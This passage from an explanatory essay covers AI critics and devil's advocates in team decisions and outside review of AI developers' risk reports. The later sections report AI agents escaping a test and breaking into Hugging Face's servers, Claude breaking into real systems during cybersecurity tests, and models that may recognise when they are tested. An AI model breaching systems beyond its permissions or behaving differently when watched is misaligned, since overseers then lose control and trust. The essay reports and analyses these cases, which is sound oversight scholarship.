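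A simpler and better use of AI here would have been a program with all three members' information, which could have counted the ratings and found the best candidate every time. A facilitator that sees none of the facts makes more sense where secrecy prevents people from pooling their files, as it often does in intelligence work.

### Speaking for a junior colleague

An AI objector could also help someone who already disagrees but is afraid to say so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, for example when choosing a new team leader.

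Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o wrote a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that a colleague was behind some of the objections. The juniors gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

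| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The researchers designed the anonymous channel to protect juniors, but it left them feeling less safe. Interviews suggest this was because juniors watched the group pass over their ideas when the AI relayed them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nemeth found that authentic dissent stimulates more thought than an assigned objection, and the relay made the juniors' authentic dissent look like an assigned objection.

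The experiment can't show whether either version improved decisions, because each AI condition had only about a dozen juniors and the options had no right answer. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that such systems should make sure others hear and acknowledge minority views, instead of only increasing how much the minority says.

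Counterarguments that came openly from the AI worked better for the juniors, perhaps because they made disagreement seem normal. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior also felt less alone after the AI objected, but another thought it was a waste of energy if the decision stayed the same.

Dissent can also help when the apparent consensus is among machines. In experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from panels of AI systems. When the whole panel agreed, people felt strong pressure to conform and relied too much on its advice. A minority opinion eased that pressure, but a sharply divided panel confused people and made them less accurate. Panels of three were better than a single adviser, but increasing the number to five brought no further improvement.

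### When the critic shares the adviser's mistakes

An AI critic is most useful when it is right about the questions that the AI adviser gets wrong. Two systems that learned from similar data may instead fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both are wrong on yes-or-no questions:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

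Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains.

Suppose that an adviser and a critic each answer 1,000 questions and each get 100 wrong. Unlike a devil's advocate, this critic objects only when it disagrees. The middle column below uses a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between the written answers of different models. The last column assumes that the two share 80 of their mistakes:

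| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 | Mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's mistakes that the critic misses | 10 | 33 | 80 |
| Adviser's mistakes that the critic catches | 90 | 67 | 20 |
| Right answers that the critic disputes | 90 | 67 | 20 |
| Chance of a mistake when both agree | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Without a critic, the team knows that one answer in ten is wrong. If it adds a critic and assumes that the critic's errors are independent, it will think that agreement reduces the risk to 1%, when the true figure could be 8%, as in the last row.

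Only half of the critic's objections in each column are right, because the critic is no more accurate than the adviser. A team that always accepted its objections would correct some mistakes and make just as many new ones. The team benefits from checking the disputed answers by other means. If the two make errors independently, the team could find 90 of the 100 mistakes by checking these 180 answers instead of all 1,000.

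A devil's advocate that objects to every answer never misses a wrong one, but the team can't use its objections to decide which answers to check. To be useful, it has to point out real flaws, and an AI may be unable to find a flaw in an answer it would have given itself.

Buying the critic from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. By one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but 8.9% of false claims were still accepted by both models, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. By another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy matters at least as much as whether the two come from the same family.

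Better models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and harder questions explained little of it.

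*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of overlap depends on the baseline. For example, some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so even models with nothing in common would often choose them. But a team that relies on a critic has the same problem whatever causes the overlap.

Adding more AI critics is also a poor remedy. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. People who consult AI can also lose their independence from one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that forecasters who all use the same few models may produce forecasts hardly more varied than the models' own.

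An AI critic can also pick up errors from the team it is supposed to challenge. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests of AI models on 61 medical cases, in which the models received notes from an expert, misleading notes or no notes. The notes could steer the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. An AI critic that reads a strike cell's chat all morning might therefore come to share the cell's belief, as a human reviewer might.

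Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that works even when nobody knows the answer. The team asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept the same pair, they are wrong about the same claim. But the check can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, rejecting the true claim and accepting the false one.

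Giving the critic different evidence would probably improve its criticism more than using a model from a different company. At Minab, a mediocre model with a recent satellite image would have been a better critic than an excellent model with the old database.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A team with an AI critic should ideally perform better than either its human members or the AI would alone, but combinations of people and AI often don't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

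In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find new studies and extract their results. It covers generative AI, such as language models, whereas the first analysis covered mostly older kinds. The results are in standard deviations:

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

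The weakness of earlier AI therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the second row of the update is based on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

A human-AI team can be less accurate than its better member alone because people don't know when to overrule the AI. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where people overrule it. Someone who is right 70% of the time will find it hard to pick out those cases when the AI is right 90% of the time, unless they have information that the AI lacks.

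However, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who reviewed court judgments with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. The task consisted of separate legal requirements, which may have made those mistakes easier to spot. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the researchers warn that this division may not be the cause.

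Most of these experiments gave people an AI's suggestions, not its objections, so they provide little direct evidence about devil's advocates. They do show that experiments on advocates should test whether a group with RiskComp and an AI critic beats both the group alone and RiskComp alone, which was right on about 56% of the cases in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

Trials of AI devil's advocates in medicine, security or military planning are hard to find. The nearest medical equivalent is an AI second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors saw the AI's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

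Doctors also struggle to resist a bad second opinion from an AI. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased AI answer often kept their first answer or changed it for the worse, and showing them the AI's reasoning did not help. This counts against the hope that people will recognise a fluent but mistaken objection if they can read the argument behind it.

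*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes an example from military planning, the Gamebreaker programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2020. Its AI systems looked for imbalances in simulated wargames and for strategies that commanders might overlook. This is closer to a red cell's work than to a red team's.

### A persuasive critic with no opponent

The seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment could ignore the AI, but newer systems are harder to ignore. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policies. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point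 scale. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. AI also raised the average donation by 21 pence when people could give away part of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded, and five to ten months later the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters for an election but not for a strike cell, because the cell acts on its beliefs within the hour.

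The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders made more false claims.

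A devil's advocate has to argue its side whether or not that side is right, as these AI systems did. If it persuades equally well either way, it will talk a team out of good judgements as well as bad ones. An opponent of equal skill changes this. In an invented example, a skilled persuader triples a listener's odds in favour of whichever side it argues, and the evidence that comes up is worth a factor of 1.5 in favour of the truth. The listener starts undecided:

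| Who argues | Final odds | What the listener believes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, for the truth | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 for the truth | 82% sure of the truth |
| One AI, for a falsehood | 3 / 1.5 = 2 to 1 for the falsehood | 67% sure of the falsehood |
| Two equal AIs, one on each side | 1.5 to 1 for the truth | 60% sure of the truth |

When two opponents are equally skilled, neither gains an advantage from skill, so only the evidence sways the listener, who ends up less sure but correct. This fits the experiments in which people abandoned right answers far more often after hearing a single AI adviser than after hearing a debate.

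A group defending its judgement against an AI may not be evenly matched with it. In the experiments with AI advocates, the groups faced older models that mostly asked short or gentle questions, so the greater risk was that the groups would ignore them. A current model instructed to win could send several hundred words of plausible objections before anyone had typed a reply. A team of experts might resist better than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, who had no colleagues to consult during conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

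One remedy is to have a second AI system defend the team's judgement, which turns the exercise into a debate. Another is to limit the length and speed of the critic's messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This limit would also make the critic less persuasive when it is right, so a team that uses the limit should spend the time saved on checking the critic's facts.

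## Outside review of an AI developer's own risk report

A company that develops AI is a human-machine team that has to judge the danger of its own products. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure appears in a critic's list of complaints about the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude helped measure its own share of the work.

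Anthropic develops its models and also reports on how dangerous they are. It knows them better than anyone else does, but a finding that they were too dangerous would cost it a great deal of money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, METR accepted the company's main conclusion about its latest models but rejected much of the argument for it.

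### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

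The argument consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly abilities to do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
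5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low.

Four arguments support the third claim. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument, yet it concludes that it is "very unlikely".

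That step can be sound if the four arguments are independent. Suppose each finding is three times as likely if a model is well aligned as if it is not. Together, four independent findings multiply the odds of good alignment by 3⁴, or 81. But if one hidden fault could escape all four checks, the true factor may be closer to 3. For example, a model that recognises when people are testing it could have looked safe in earlier versions and in the final tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

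The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any flaw Claude points out could be useful, because staff can check it. Its approval would be much weaker evidence, since a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

A company's report on itself can still be candid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews several embarrassing episodes that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He finds Anthropic's report useful as long as it doesn't leave out the worst episodes, but readers can't check whether it does.

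### What METR accepted and what it rejected

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

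It is consistent to accept the conclusion and reject most of the support, because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong. The model has to be misaligned, it has to be capable enough to cause the catastrophe, and the safeguards have to fail. If the second is very unlikely, the risk is low whatever the reviewer thinks of the other two. In this invented example, a company and a reviewer agree about capability and nothing else:

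| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that it is capable enough | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.64% |
| Risk if the chance that it is capable enough rises to 50% | 0.5% | 16% |

The company and the reviewer could both call the present risk low, although the reviewer's figure is 32 times the company's. The difference becomes important once the models improve, because the company would still put the risk at half a percent and the reviewer would put it at about one in six. A reader who knew only that the two had agreed would not expect such a large gap.

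METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and may not last long. Anthropic is now developing its AI twice as fast as last year, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story about a later METR assessment.

METR reached a similar verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of the report about AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and updated it in the same report.

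An earlier review shows that criticism can change a report. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes that it said it expected the public version of the report to include.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review. It commented on a draft, and METR made minor changes in response but kept its conclusions. The public therefore doesn't know whether Anthropic accepts that limited capability was the main reason the risk was low. If it does, it needs better safeguards before its models become much more capable. Gerber's proposal that military planners record why they reject a red team's findings would suit AI developers too.

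### What a report can leave out

METR based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who reads only the report can spot weak arguments in it but will struggle to notice facts it leaves out.

An episode from the same summer shows that the underlying records can reveal more than a developer has reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company disclosed three on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

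Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious. This search was far more thorough, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

Preparing the records for METR, an outside reviewer, exposed the gap without METR having to raise an objection. This is only one case, but it was a real error that Anthropic's own search had missed.

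The developer also has to interpret what it finds. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents resulted from the error and were not a sign that Claude had the wrong goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, according to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The error explains how Claude reached the internet but not everything it did there. The Pentagon made a similar mistake in Kabul when it took a fireball as proof of explosives and accepted the explanation that suited it before ruling out the other.

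Outsiders can also test the safeguards directly, as a red team would. METR's *Updates* lists two such three-week exercises in 2026. In the first, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one person to test OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. These results are more informative than a verdict on a report, because the developer can fix each weakness and have someone test it again.

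### Who may look, redact and stop

Reviewers' access has grown quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The developers decided which non-public facts METR could publish.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave them hardware and desks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

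The terms can be compared with those of METR's October review, which METR agreed to before Anthropic's announcement:

| | METR's October review | METR staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What may they see? | The internal risk report | Almost everything that the company's own risk team sees | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
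| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Can they stop a model? | No | No announced power to | No announced power to |

Anthropic redacted less under the stricter terms. It could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic probably redacted more in November because METR had seen more confidential material.

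Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that transparency matters more for AI than for an ordinary audit. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so that others can argue about what it means. Where publication would reveal too much, a second group of reviewers could see the same material and write down its conclusions before talking to METR,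 which would at least show whether two independent groups agree. However, Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. Its evidence on independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

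Those ties justify caution, since reviewers who adopt a team's view can tell it little it doesn't already know. But METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic could still veto the review, and a reviewer that had lost its independence would probably have been less critical. METR can also hire more people, as it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government, and a bank can't dismiss them. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can examine decisions and criticise them in public, but as with the military's red teams after Kabul, nobody has to act on their findings. They provide checks and balances only in the weak sense that a company may change a decision to avoid a bad review.

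If reviewers could block a model, six people would have to rely on their own judgement without settled methods, and they could block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. A power to delay a model until the company answered a specific question would be easier to justify, because a short delay, unlike a catastrophe, is reversible. No reviewer has yet tested the existing terms by giving a very unwelcome verdict, since METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews of the August report that the risk was low.

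### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers still depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on drafts, interviews with staff, and written answers. An employee who doubts the company's account is an authentic dissenter with direct knowledge, and a reviewer can report that doubt outside the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how safe it is for employees to help reviewers in this way.

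On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happened | An investigation found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, in a "breach of trust" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |
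| Contact with outsiders | No details given | Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job |
| Care with secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to their letter |
| Effect on dissent | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | They fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged open disagreement |

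OpenAI brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter, researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. Protecting secrets is also a legitimate concern when outsiders are involved. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

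The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to reviewers even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who knows that three colleagues were dismissed over sensitive information, but not what they did wrong, can't tell which conversations with a reviewer are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing secrets by publishing rules on what staff may tell an approved reviewer and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

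Outside review at OpenAI continued after the firings. METR reported on its test of the company's monitoring on 22 October, and the agreements with the embedded assessors followed in November. Those assessors can now read some internal material, so they depend less on employees who are willing to talk. But OpenAI and the assessors set the scope of the work together, and an assessor who doesn't know about a problem may never ask for the records that would reveal it.
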